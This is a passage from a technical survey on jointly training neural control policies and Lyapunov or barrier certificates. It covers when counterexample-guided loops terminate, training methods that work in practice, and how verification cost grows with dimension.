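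In both constructions, the plant's next state is just the network's output. A loop that can change the policy could make that output zero and finish at once. The two results therefore limit verifying a given policy more than they limit co-training. Co-training has the same difficulty only when the plant itself is complicated, and Schilling and Zimmermann note that reachability is undecidable for some plants even without a controller.

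### How a termination proof works

Some restricted loops have been proven to end. Such a proof must rule out an endless series of ever-smaller corrections, which can occur even when the certificate has only one parameter. Suppose $c$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the certificate is valid if $c \ge x$ for every state $x$ between 0 and 0.9. The learner starts at $c = 0$ and raises $c$ just enough to satisfy each new counterexample. The verifier always returns the state halfway between $c$ and 0.9, so $c$ takes the values 0, 0.45, 0.675, 0.7875 and so on. The gap to 0.9 halves in each round but never closes, so the loop never ends, even though every counterexample is real, the learner satisfies all of them, and every $c$ from 0.9 to 1 is valid.

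A learner that picks the middle of the remaining range avoids this. It starts with 0.5, and the verifier returns 0.7. The remaining range is now 0.7 to 1, so the learner tries 0.85, and the verifier returns 0.875. The next candidate is 0.9375, which is valid. Each failure removes at least half of the range, so if the valid candidates form an interval of any fixed width, the learner must find one within a limited number of rounds.

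With more parameters, the argument needs the certificate to be linear in them:

$$V_c(x) = c_1 g_1(x) + \dots + c_r g_r(x),$$

where the $g_j$ are fixed functions, such as products of state variables. At a fixed state with a fixed action, each Lyapunov condition is then a linear inequality in $c$. A counterexample therefore confines the valid parameters to one side of a plane that the failed candidate is not on. The set of valid parameters is an intersection of such half-spaces, so it is convex. If that set contains a small ball, and the learner always picks a point near the centre of what remains, the volume shrinks by a fixed share each round and cannot shrink for long without the learner finding a valid point. Optimisation theorists call this a cutting-plane method.

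Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, take the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. By a known theorem, each cut then leaves at most a fraction $1 - \frac{1}{r}$ of the volume. If the search starts in a box of half-width $\Delta$ and gives up once the remaining volume is smaller than that of a box of half-width $\delta$, the number of rounds is at most

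$$\frac{r \ln(\Delta/\delta)}{-\ln(1 - 1/r)}.$$

For 10 parameters and a ratio $\Delta/\delta$ of 100, this bound is $10 \times 4.605 / 0.1054$, or about 437 rounds. Tracking the volume of the ellipsoid gives a better bound. The volume falls to at most $\frac{8}{9}$ of its previous value each round, so the denominator becomes $-\ln\frac{8}{9} \approx 0.1178$ and the bound drops to about 391 rounds. With 100 parameters, the two bounds are about 45,800 and 3,900, because the first grows with the square of the number of parameters $r$ and the second grows in proportion to $r$.

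These numbers are small for a search in ten dimensions, where a uniform grid fine enough to guarantee a point inside a ball of radius $\delta$ would need about $10^{25}$ candidates.

### Three loops that end

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan search for a control Lyapunov function. The requirement that some action lowers $V$ is not linear in $c$, because a different action may work for each candidate. They solve this with a demonstrator, typically a slow controller that plans ahead by optimisation. At each counterexample, the demonstrator supplies one action, and the learner requires $V$ to fall under that action. One of their examples, a cart with a rotating arm inside it, has four state variables, so its quadratic certificate has 10 coefficients, as in the calculation above.

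The loop ends either with a valid function or with a proof that no function of the chosen form works robustly with the demonstrator's actions, where "robustly" means that every set of coefficients within $\delta$ also works. A poor demonstrator can make the loop miss a function that would work with other actions, but it cannot make the loop accept an invalid one. A formula derives the final controller from $V$, and the loop trains no policy.

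*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) keeps a trained ReLU policy fixed and searches for a certificate $V(x) = x^\top P x$, which is linear in the matrix $P$. A mixed-integer solver acts as the verifier. If the set of valid matrices contains a ball of radius $\epsilon$, the loop ends after at most a constant times $n^3/\epsilon^2$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of state variables. On a two-variable system whose policy had three hidden layers, the loop took 10 rounds and about 10 seconds of solver time. If no valid matrix exists, the guarantee does not apply. The loop may still collect counterexamples that no matrix can satisfy, which would prove that no quadratic certificate exists.

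Hsieh and colleagues extend the method to black-box systems, where they know only a Lipschitz constant and the motion at the states they choose to sample. They stop the search after a fixed number of rounds (40 in their experiments), which also rules out certificates with more than a certain robustness. For a quadratic certificate of a two-variable system, their formula implies that 40 rounds rule out only balls of radius about 0.45, nearly the search box's half-width of 0.5. Ruling out a radius of 0.01 would take about 1.8 million rounds by their formula, but only about 100 by the ellipsoid bound. These are worst cases, and their successful runs on polynomial systems took at most seven rounds.

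### Why the proof fails for a neural pair

None of the three loops trains a neural policy or a neural certificate. Several of the proof's conditions fail when the policy and certificate networks are trained together.

A network's output depends nonlinearly on its hidden-layer weights, so the valid weights may not form a convex set. For example, suppose a closed loop halves the state at each step and the certificate is $V(x) = \max(w_1 x, 0) + \max(w_2 x, 0)$. The weights $(1, -1)$ give $V(x) = |x|$, which is valid, and swapping the two neurons gives $(-1, 1)$ and the same function. Their midpoint is $(0, 0)$, which makes $V$ zero everywhere and is not a valid certificate. The valid weights fill two opposite quarters of the plane, so any straight cut through the failed candidate $(0, 0)$ would remove half of them. Freezing the hidden layers and training only the output weights would restore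 linearity. Hsieh and colleagues describe such a certificate, a quadratic function of $\tanh(x_i)$, but it can represent far fewer functions than a fully trained network.

The argument still fails for linear policies and quadratic certificates if both can vary. Consider a two-variable system whose next state equals the action. One policy sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(4x_2, 0)$ and another sends it to $(0, 4x_1)$. Both bring every state to zero in two steps, and their certificates are $x_1^2 + 20x_2^2$ and $20x_1^2 + x_2^2$, respectively. The average of the two policies sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(2x_2, 2x_1)$, which doubles the distance from zero at every step, so the average of these two valid pairs is not valid. A common workaround is to fix the policy while improving the certificate, then swap. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan report that such alternating searches usually get stuck and fail.

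Gradient descent may also return a candidate that fails at counterexamples already used in training. Hsieh and colleagues distinguish learners that treat counterexamples as hard constraints from those that only penalise violations, as the Lyapunov risk does. If a learner that only penalises violations returns a candidate that fails at an old counterexample, the round rules out nothing new, and the loop can in principle cycle. A learner that must satisfy every sample may instead never finish a round of training. Abate and colleagues observed a milder problem, similar to the one-parameter example. The learner overfits each new counterexample, and the verifier returns a long series of states close together. They add random states near each counterexample to break up such series.

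*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* uses a fixed-size store of counterexamples. This further weakens the argument that the loop must end, because discarding a counterexample readmits the candidates it had ruled out.

The verifier may also reject a valid certificate. For a pendulum with a neural controller, Hsieh and colleagues' loop stopped without an answer after about 78,000 samples, because the controller reacted so sharply that the Lipschitz constants were around 10,000. They checked the same candidate with dReal and the actual equations, and found it valid. With a grid check, a certificate that meets every condition by a margin will pass once the grids over states and noise are fine enough. This assumes that the networks stay the same, but Žikelić and colleagues retrain both networks whenever they refine the grid.

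Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan also use a loose verifier. It checks polynomial conditions with a convex relaxation, which can reject a valid function and return a matrix that corresponds to no actual state. The learner treats this matrix as a counterexample, which removes the rejected candidate from the search. The loop therefore still ends, but it may miss a certificate that the relaxation cannot confirm.

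Even if all the conditions held, the bound on the number of rounds would be too large to be practical. The certificate network that Žikelić and colleagues use for the pendulum has about 17,000 weights, and at a ratio of 100 the ellipsoid bound would be about 670,000 rounds. Their unsuccessful runs completed 7 to 10 rounds in three hours.

### What the RASM convergence theorem covers

Žikelić and colleagues prove that their loss tends to zero as the number of noise samples grows, but only for pairs that already pass the verifier's check. This convergence result, described earlier, does not concern the loop.

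Suppose that at some state $V$ is 5, its true expected next value is 4.5, and the margin $\tau K$ is 0.3. The condition holds because 4.5 is below 5 − 0.3 = 4.7. But the learner estimates the expected value by averaging random draws. If single draws have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 16 draws is above 4.7 about one time in five, and the learner then penalises a state that satisfies the condition. With 100 draws this happens about 2% of the time, and with 400 almost never. Because there are finitely many training states, the law of large numbers implies that, with enough draws, the learner is unlikely to make this mistake at even one of them.

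The theorem therefore rules out one kind of failure, in which sampling error keeps pushing the learner away from a valid pair of controller and certificate. Because the argument holds the weights fixed, it does not show that gradient descent will reach such a pair. Taking more noise samples also does not help a learner stuck at weights where the loss is positive and its gradient is zero.

### Whether there is a certificate to find

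Completeness also requires that the networks the loop can represent include a valid pair. Converse theorems, like the earlier one for barrier certificates, partly establish this. Korda proves one for polynomial systems with neural controllers. If the closed loop satisfies a condition close to exponential stability (where the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least geometrically), then a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on any bounded region. The theorem does not limit the polynomial's degree. Korda's undecidability result implies that no formula could compute a sufficient search size for every system from its coefficients and weights.

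For networks, a short calculation helps. Suppose $V$ falls by at least $\epsilon$ at every required state, and a network $W$ differs from $V$ by at most $\eta$ everywhere. Then

$$W(g(x)) \le V(g(x)) + \eta \le V(x) - \epsilon + \eta \le W(x) - \epsilon + 2\eta,$$

so $W$ also falls whenever $\eta < \epsilon/2$. The same steps work for expected values. Since networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, a RASM that meets its conditions with some room to spare has a neural counterpart. For stability at a single point, the calculation fails close to the equilibrium, where the fall shrinks to zero. In continuous time the network must match the slopes of $V$ as well as its values. In every case the required network may be larger than the one the user chose, and a suitable policy has to exist as well.

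Some safe systems of Schilling and Zimmermann's type have no barrier certificate in the form of a ReLU network with rational weights, however large the network. If they all had one, a program could find it by checking every such network in turn, since each check takes finite time. A second program could simulate the system from its single starting state and stop if it reached an unsafe state. One of the two programs would always finish, so together they would decide whether the system is safe, which is an undecidable problem. These systems rely on exact arithmetic and unlimited counters, so ordinary engineered systems probably do not behave like this.

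### What a timeout means

Abate and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a timeout does not mean no certificate exists. They ran their loop with networks of different sizes on discs of increasing radius. At radius 500, the loop timed out with two hidden neurons but succeeded in 12 seconds with 50. At radius 100, it succeeded with every network that had one hidden layer but timed out with four of the five that had two hidden layers. A valid certificate existed in each case, and the failed runs had either too small a network or a training or verification problem that was too hard.

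| How the loop ends | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The verifier proves every condition | The pair is valid |
| No parameters satisfy the collected linear constraints | No certificate of that form exists for the given actions |
| A cutting-plane loop reaches its proven limit | Any certificate of that form is less robust than the chosen margin |
| The verifier reaches its finest resolution without an answer | The candidate is still undecided |
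| Neural co-training runs out of time | Nothing about whether a valid pair exists |

Two of these endings are real negative results, and both depend on a convex learner, which can prove that a set of constraints has no solution. When gradient descent fails to bring the loss to zero, the constraints may conflict, or the learner may be stuck.

A counterexample that remains at the timeout is evidence only against the certificate. Simulation can test the policy itself. If a noiseless run from an allowed starting state enters the unsafe set, the policy is unsafe and has no barrier certificate. With noise, a single bad run proves little, but if the success rate over many simulated runs is far below the required probability $p$, the policy almost certainly has no RASM for that $p$. The user then has to change the policy or accept a lower probability.

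## What makes joint training succeed in practice

In the one-dimensional example, a single counterexample was enough to repair the controller and certificate, because the correction needed at −1 also worked at every other negative state. Training from a poor start is usually harder. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report that without a good initial controller and certificate, the learner cannot easily eliminate the counterexamples, which accumulate until training fails. They think counterexample training can usually only refine a pair that already almost works.

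The controller and certificate depend on each other, since an unstable closed loop has no certificate and a badly shaped certificate trains the controller to steer the wrong way. Changing a network's weights also changes its output at many states, so fixing one violation can create others. When the pair almost works, violations are small and confined to a few places, and small corrections remove them. When the certificate condition fails in much of the region, the corrections are large and often conflict, so new counterexamples can appear faster than training removes the old ones.

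Some counterexamples give the learner no gradient. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye et al., 2026) describes a case with the certificate $V(x) = x^2 + \sin^2(\pi x)$, which has a local maximum at $P \approx 0.56$ and a local minimum at $Q \approx 0.90$. The system is $\dot x = u - x(x-P)(x-Q)$, and the target is $x = 0$. If the policy outputs $u = 0$, every state between $P$ and 1 moves to $Q$ and stays there. Yet $V$ falls at every state between 0 and 1 except exactly $P$ and $Q$, so random samples almost certainly give a loss of zero.

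A solver could return $Q$ as a counterexample, but this would not help training. The rate at which $V$ changes is the slope of $V$ multiplied by the speed of the state, and both are zero at $Q$. A small change to either network therefore leaves the rate at zero, to first order. Adding a fixed margin makes the loss at $Q$ positive but leaves its gradient at zero. At states near $Q$, the gradient is nonzero but small.

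### Starting from a controller that already works

Training usually starts from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a controller from classical control theory. The LQR is the policy $u = -Kx$ that minimises the sum of $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$ over all future steps for a linear approximation of the dynamics near the equilibrium, $x_{t+1} \approx Ax_t + Bu_t$. The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for being away from the target, and $R$ sets the penalty for control effort.

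Near zero, the toy system $1.5x + 0.5x^3 + u$ is approximately $1.5x + u$. With $Q = 1$ and $R = 10$, LQR gives $K \approx 0.88$, so the linear system shrinks the state to about 62% of its value at each step. Under the same policy, the next state of the full system is about $0.62x + 0.5x^3$, which converges to zero only from states within about 0.87 of zero. LQR supplies a policy that works near the equilibrium, and joint training has to extend the region where it works.

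Ledesma Martin and Pauli found that joint training from random weights often fails to converge. They attribute this to the policy network, which is highly nonlinear at random weights and may make the closed loop unstable. They therefore train in three phases:

1. Train the policy for 1,000 epochs to imitate the LQR's actions.
2. Keep the policy fixed and train the certificate for 500 epochs, so that it takes on a reasonable shape.
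3. Train both networks for 500 epochs and run the verifier. If it fails, add its counterexamples to the training set and repeat this phase.

In one set of experiments, joint training certified the training region within a 15-minute limit in 59 of 60 runs, which covered six kinds of certificate on two systems with five random seeds each. All 60 runs began with LQR imitation, so the results do not show how much the imitation contributed. The tasks were also fairly easy, since both systems have two state variables and the pendulum's motor can exert about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

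Wei and colleagues also start from LQR, because random starts often failed on their higher-dimensional systems. They set the policy's Lipschitz limit at or slightly above the size of the LQR gain $K$, since a network with a lower limit could not reproduce the LQR policy. Niloy and colleagues, whose systems vary with a measured parameter, compute a linear controller at several values of that parameter and train one network to match them all.

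Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to LQR for initialising the controller. It can train over the whole region rather than just near the equilibrium, and its reward can penalise unsafe states, which LQR ignores. But it has to run long enough. Žikelić and colleagues' training loop failed on the pendulum after weak pretraining. Li and colleagues object that both methods need careful tuning and knowledge of the particular system.

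### Choosing the training states

Their alternative uses a theorem of Vladimir Zubov's. An ordinary Lyapunov function need not show where the region of attraction ends, but a Zubov function $W$ does. It is 0 at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at the region's edge. One such function is

$$W(x_0) = \tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty \lVert x(t)\rVert^p\,dt\Big),$$

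where $x(t)$ is the trajectory from $x_0$, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The integral accumulates a power of the distance from the equilibrium for as long as the system runs. It is infinite if the state never settles, and then $W$ is 1.

For the closed loop $\dot x = -x + x^3$, with $a = 1$ and $p = 2$, the formula gives $W(x) = x^2/(2 - x^2)$. $W$ is 0.14 at $x = 0.5$, 0.68 at $x = 0.9$, and 1 at $x = \pm 1$, the boundary of the region of attraction.

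Simulating every trajectory until it settles would make training slow. Li and colleagues instead simulate for a short time $T$ and let the certificate network estimate the rest:

$$W(x_0) = \tanh\Big(a\int_0^T \lVert x(t)\rVert^p\,dt + \tanh^{-1} W(x(T))\Big).$$

About 50 one-millisecond steps are often enough. Reinforcement learning trains value functions similarly, using the estimate at a later state to correct the estimate at the current one.

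The certificate network approximates $W$, so the set where its output is below some level close to 1 gives a running estimate of the region of attraction. The learner draws one batch of training states from inside this set and another from states where the network's output is as close to 1 as possible. Without the first batch, the estimated region might collapse towards the equilibrium, and the second is needed to push it to grow. Uniform sampling does not provide this mixture in higher dimensions. On cartpole, a cart that balances a pole and has four state variables, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so on average fewer than ten of 1,000 uniform samples would fall inside it.

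The training box also starts small and grows. The learner regularly simulates trajectories from the current estimate, then enlarges the box to contain the farthest states that the converging trajectories visited, plus a margin. This helps with systems like the pendulum, which may swing outwards before returning. In a fixed box, such a trajectory could leave the checked region even though the policy handles it well.

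This first stage produces a policy and a certificate that almost work. The second stage is ordinary counterexample training with gradient search, plus a penalty that keeps the certificate's values near the equilibrium and at the edge of the box from changing much. Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on cartpole:

| Training on cartpole | Formal proof | Gradient search finds no violation | Simulated trajectories converge |
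|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, Zubov sampling | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gradient search and simulation showed the same pattern on a planar quadrotor, but the full method had no formal result there. With the first stage alone, the policy worked in every simulation but the certificate failed every search, so the counterexample stage was mainly needed to make a good policy provable. The random-sampling row shows that two stages are not enough if the first one trains on the wrong states.

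The version of counterexample training in the table had no LQR or reinforcement-learning start, so its failure on cartpole does not mean that counterexample training always fails there. In the same paper's comparison, *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, which relies on such a start, succeeded on cartpole with all five seeds. However, its certified region had a volume of only 0.021, against 306 for the two-stage method. Gaps like this are partly due to the choice of box. For example, the paper on certified training, discussed below, uses a cartpole box with a volume of 16, so no method confined to that box could come close to 306.

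The quality of individual counterexamples may matter too. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses an exact verifier for ReLU networks, so every counterexample it trains on is a real violation. It replaces each counterexample with the worst violation nearby before training, and its loss also slightly penalizes states that only just satisfy the conditions. The demonstration trains a certificate for a pendulum that already has a neural controller.

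### Training on the verifier's bounds

A controller and certificate can satisfy the conditions at every state and still be hard to verify. In the earlier example of a closed loop that halves the state, $V(x) = |x|$ decreases everywhere on the box from 0.4 to 1, so a loss computed from individual states is zero. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic still has to split the box, because its lower bound on the decrease is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. If the policy shrank the state to 35% instead, the bound would be $0.4 - 0.35 = 0.05$, and the whole box would pass without splitting. Training favors the second policy only if the loss uses this bound.

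*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* trains on such bounds. Its training examples are small boxes that together cover the region, rather than individual states. For each box, bound propagation computes an upper limit on the violation, which the learner reduces by gradient descent. After every epoch, the learner splits each box that has not passed along the coordinate that lowers the loss most. A second loss term, with a very small weight, penalises the worst violation that gradient search finds in each box. A third loss term keeps the certified region from shrinking, and applies whenever the region contains too small a share of randomly drawn states.

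The verifier can start from the boxes used in training instead of dividing the region again from scratch. For a planar quadrotor, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with about 29 million, of which 95.6% passed without further splitting. The verifier split the rest and completed the proof.

With this head start, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the pair that Yang and colleagues trained, and the certified region was 16 times larger. However, training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time was slightly longer. On a harder version, in which the controller estimates its state from a distance sensor, the method cut the total time from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. The certified region was 164 times larger, although it still filled only about 0.1% of the box. Without the training boxes, the verifier had not finished this task after 12 hours.

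*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) applies the same idea without a certificate. The method starts from a box of initial states and uses bound propagation to compute a box that contains every possible next state, then repeats this for each time step. The loss rewards boxes that approach the goal and penalises overlap with obstacles and large volume. "Relaxed" refers to the verifier, which is fast and sound but gives loose bounds.

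The clearest experiment compared two policies for a unicycle, a simple wheeled vehicle, trained with different weights on the volume term. The vehicle moved almost identically under both policies, but the boxes were much tighter with the larger weight. In this case, training on the bounds made the behaviour easier to verify without changing it much. In another test, a linear policy steered every simulated trajectory around the obstacles, but its boxes overlapped one of them. A neural policy reached the goal in 24 steps with every box clear of the obstacles, which proves safety for those steps. The method also worked over 20 steps on a quadrotor model with six state variables.

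Proofs of this kind normally cover a fixed number of steps from a fixed set of initial states. To cover later steps as well, Chaudhury and colleagues add a term that encourages successive boxes to stop moving. In one unicycle run, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so once the vehicle is in the earlier box, it can never leave. That box was about 5.5 units long and the goal region was 1 unit long, so the result proves that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside it.

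### Conditions that hold by construction

If a network's form guarantees a condition, the learner does not have to enforce it and the verifier does not have to check it. The simplest example concerns the equilibrium itself. To hold a system at its target, the policy must output the right action there, and this action is often not zero. Li and colleagues found that the published code for Chang and colleagues' path-following task forces the action to be zero at the target, where the vehicle actually has to steer along a curve. The target is then not an equilibrium, and the stability guarantee fails. The final solver check excludes a small ball around the target, so it could easily miss the error. Li and colleagues avoid it with the policy

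$$\pi(x) = c\,\tanh\Big(N(x) - N(x^*) + \tanh^{-1}\big(u^*/c\big)\Big),$$

where $N$ is a network and $u^*$ is the action that holds the system at $x^*$. The policy outputs exactly $u^*$ at the target for any weights, and never exceeds the limit $c$. The only real restriction is that it cannot use the full force $c$, only come arbitrarily close.

Positivity is also easy to build in, but a positive certificate can still have false dips like the one at $Q$. In continuous time, a valid Lyapunov function cannot have a flat point except at the equilibrium, because $V$ would not be falling there. Zhong and colleagues rule out other flat points with $V(x) = \lVert\Psi(x)\rVert^2$, where $\Psi$ is a smooth invertible network with $\Psi(0) = 0$. This $V$ is the bowl $\lVert x\rVert^2$ under a smooth, invertible distortion, which cannot create a second dip. Each layer of $\Psi$ leaves some coordinates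 unchanged, and scales and shifts the others by amounts that depend on the unchanged ones. The scale factors are exponentials, so they are never zero and every layer can be inverted.

In the control experiment, a standard certificate network learned a function with several minima, and the trajectories did not reach the target. Replacing only that network with PolarNet gave a policy that stabilised the whole region. The two-variable system was designed to expose this problem, so the test shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. For a single equilibrium in continuous time, requiring the certificate to have only one flat point is a mild restriction, because such a Lyapunov function provably exists whenever the dynamics are Lipschitz. PolarNet is less suitable for systems with several stable equilibria. The restriction is also unnecessary in discrete time, because the state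 can jump over a local minimum. For example, if a policy brings every state to zero in one step, any positive $V$ is valid, however many local minima it has.

Polyak–Łojasiewicz networks (PLNets), introduced in 2024, also have a single minimum. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the form $V(x) = \tfrac12\lVert G(x) - G(0)\rVert^2$, where $G$ scales every distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $\nu$. This keeps $V$ between $\tfrac12\mu^2\lVert x\rVert^2$ and $\tfrac12\nu^2\lVert x\rVert^2$, but also limits the shape of the certified region. With their values of $\mu = 0.5$ and $\nu = 2$, the farthest point on the boundary of a sublevel set is at most four times as far from the equilibrium as the nearest one. A system whose region of attraction is long and thin would need a larger ratio $\nu/\mu$.

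On the pendulum, PLNets passed the verifier in the first round with every seed, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average. Their certified regions were also more than three times as large. A quadratic certificate, which is even more restricted, passed in the first round too. On path tracking, its certified region had more than twice the area of the PLNets' region after the researchers extended the verified box outwards until a check failed. On small problems like these, the extra flexibility of a neural certificate may hurt more than it helps.

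None of these forms guarantees the decrease condition, because that condition also depends on the policy and the dynamics. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, come closest. Alongside the real closed loop $F(x)$ they define a modified one, the surrogate:

$$\hat F(x) = F(x) - q\,\max\big(0,\; q \cdot F(x) + \omega(x)\big), \qquad q = \frac{\nabla V(x)}{\lVert\nabla V(x)\rVert}.$$

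The unit vector $q$ points straight uphill on $V$, and $\omega(x)$ is the required downhill speed. Suppose $q = (1, 0)$, the real system moves at $F = (0.3, 1)$, and $\omega = 0.2$. The state then moves uphill at 0.3, so the formula subtracts 0.5 from the first coordinate and gives $(-0.2, 1)$, which moves downhill at the required speed. The surrogate is therefore stable for any weights, but it differs from the real system. Training reduces this difference, which is 0.5 at this state.

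This gap is the violation of the decrease condition divided by the slope of $V$, so the loss is close to the decrease term in the Lyapunov risk. In the one-dimensional example, however, the learner could lower its loss by flattening the certificate. Here, scaling $V$ down to flatten it doesn't lower the loss, because multiplying $V$ by a constant leaves $q$ unchanged.

The policy is a stabilising linear controller plus a correction that vanishes faster than linearly at the equilibrium, so the real system is guaranteed to converge from some neighbourhood of that point. Farther out, the decrease condition still needs a proof, and Pauli and Barreau did not run a formal verifier. In tests with five seeds, their policies converged from all 24 starting states on each of two systems. The method requires dynamics in which the action enters linearly, and it does not limit the action's size. On one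 system, the peak action was about 8,600 with a setting that demanded a fast decrease, compared with 29 for a setting that demanded a slower one.

### How much still depends on tuning

These successes may depend on careful initialisation and many adjustments that the papers do not count. The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who ran their own method and three earlier ones with five seeds per system. The table covers the seven systems for which they report formal verification. The earlier methods do not apply to all seven.

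| Method | Systems | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* | 3 | 15 of 15 |
| Yang and colleagues | 6 | 25 of 30 |
| *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* | 7 | 22 of 35 |
| Li and colleagues | 7 | 35 of 35 |

Certified training did not succeed reliably in the comparison by Li and colleagues. It succeeded with only one of five seeds on cartpole and two of five on a pendulum with a weak motor. The original paper gives one result for each system without a success rate, and reports tuning only one setting per system, the required share of states in the certified region. Unfamiliar systems do not explain the failures, because the method succeeded in 7 of 10 runs on two systems absent from its original paper and in 15 of 25 on five that the paper includes. The true rates could be higher, since researchers who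 run a competitor's method may not get its best performance.

Small changes to the loss can matter as much as the random seed. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) compares its method with two earlier ones and reports success rates from 12% to 100%. Adding a loss term that enlarges the region of attraction raised the success rate from 55.6% to 96.7% in one configuration and from 12% to 36.7% in another, but made little difference in several others.

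The two-stage method succeeded in every run, which is good evidence that it does not need a lucky random start on systems with two to four state variables. The evidence for any single system is weaker, because a method with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty. Repeating runs with different seeds also tests only the effect of the random start, not the work of choosing settings beforehand. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights of the loss terms and the simulation step still need careful adjustment. Chaudhury and colleagues start from random network weights, without LQR, but their weight on the volume term is 0.5 in one experiment and 40 in another.

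A low success rate mainly increases computing time, because the verifier rejects the failed pairs. Training on cartpole with certified bounds takes about 49 minutes, so at one success in five, a valid pair would take roughly four hours on average. The effort spent on tuning is harder to estimate, because it takes an expert's time and the papers do not report the number of settings tried.

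## How cost grows with dimension and with the required probability

The time a proof takes depends heavily on the number of state variables. Suppose a verifier covers a region of width $w$ with cells of width $h$. If the system has $n$ state variables and $q$ noise variables, and the verifier splits the range of each noise variable into $m$ intervals, one check needs

$$\left(\frac{w}{h}\right)^n m^q$$

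evaluations of the certificate. With 100 cells per axis, the first factor is $10^4$ in two dimensions, $10^{12}$ in six and $10^{24}$ in twelve. At a billion evaluations per second, the six-dimensional check would take about 17 minutes and the twelve-dimensional one about 30 million years. Two noise variables with ten intervals each would make every check 100 times longer, and the loop repeats the check in every round.

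The cells also have to get smaller as the dimension $n$ grows, because the bounds get looser. In the grid check that Žikelić and colleagues use, every state must lie within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, where distance is the sum of the coordinate differences. The corner of a cell with side $h$ is $nh/2$ from its centre, so $h$ can be at most $2\tau/n$. With $\tau = 0.01$, a box of width 1 needs at least 100 cells per axis in two dimensions, 300 in six and 600 in twelve.

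| State variables | Cells at 100 per axis | Cells at $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^4$ | $10^4$ |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | $7 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 12 | $10^{24}$ | $2 \times 10^{33}$ |

Bound propagation also gives looser bounds as the state dimension $n$ grows. In continuous time, the decrease condition involves $\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x))$, which is a sum of $n$ products. If two quantities each range from $-h$ to $h$, the linear bounds on their product are off by $h^2$ at the centre, and the errors of $n$ such products can add up to $nh^2$. Li and colleagues, whose two-stage training method works in continuous time, identify these products as the main obstacle to verifying larger systems.

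Higher dimension also makes training harder, though less so than verification. The largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve, so in high dimensions uniform samples mostly land in the corners, where the policy may not work. Gradient search can move samples to more useful states, and each step takes about as much computation as a training step. This is why researchers can often train a policy that they cannot verify.

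### What adaptive splitting saves

Adaptive splitting saves work because the decrease condition usually needs small cells only near the equilibrium. Suppose a cell whose distance from the equilibrium, measured by its largest coordinate, is between $r$ and $2r$ can have width $r/4$. The shell between those distances then needs $16^n - 8^n$ cells, whatever $r$ is. Ten such shells, each twice as large as the one inside it, cover everything from an excluded neighbourhood out to 1,024 times its size.

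In two dimensions, the ten shells need 1,920 cells, while a uniform grid of the smallest cells would need 67 million. In six dimensions, the shells need about 165 million cells instead of $3 \times 10^{23}$. With adaptive splitting, precision near the equilibrium therefore takes relatively few extra cells, because halving the excluded neighbourhood adds only one shell. The number of cells in each shell still grows as $16^n$ with the dimension $n$.

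The saving also depends on the margin being narrow only near a single point. The boundary of the certified set has dimension $n-1$, so if the condition barely holds all along it, a verifier that needs 100 cells per axis there must check about $100^{n-1}$ cells, which is $10^{10}$ in six dimensions.

Wei and colleagues prove worst-case limits for branch-and-bound. Their verifier computes the minimum of a function over a box to within an accuracy $\delta$. On a cube of width 1, if it uses only a Lipschitz constant $K$, the number of boxes is at most proportional to

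$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,K}{\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

If it also uses the slope at the centre of each box and a limit $H$ on the curvature, this becomes

$$\left(\frac{nH}{\delta}\right)^{n/2}.$$

The table gives both limits for $K = H = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

| State variables | Lipschitz constant only | Slope and curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 \times 10^4$ | 200 |
| 4 | $1.6 \times 10^9$ | $1.6 \times 10^5$ |
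| 6 | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | $2 \times 10^8$ |
| 8 | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |

Using curvature information halves the exponent, which greatly reduces the number of boxes, but $n$ remains in the exponent. Both bounds assume that the verifier cannot discard any box early, so most real runs need far fewer boxes. The bound that uses curvature also requires a smooth function. In the setting Wei and colleagues study, the decrease condition is not smooth, partly because input limits clip the policy's output, so they derive a separate bound for it.

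*Hyperlyve* avoids some of the looseness by splitting the state space into the finitely many regions on which the certificate, a ReLU network, is linear. Within each region, the only nonlinearity left to bound comes from the closed loop. The tool lists these regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools and checks them in parallel, but their number also grows quickly with dimension. One layer of 100 neurons divides a plane into at most 5,051 regions and a six-dimensional space into at most about 1.3 billion.

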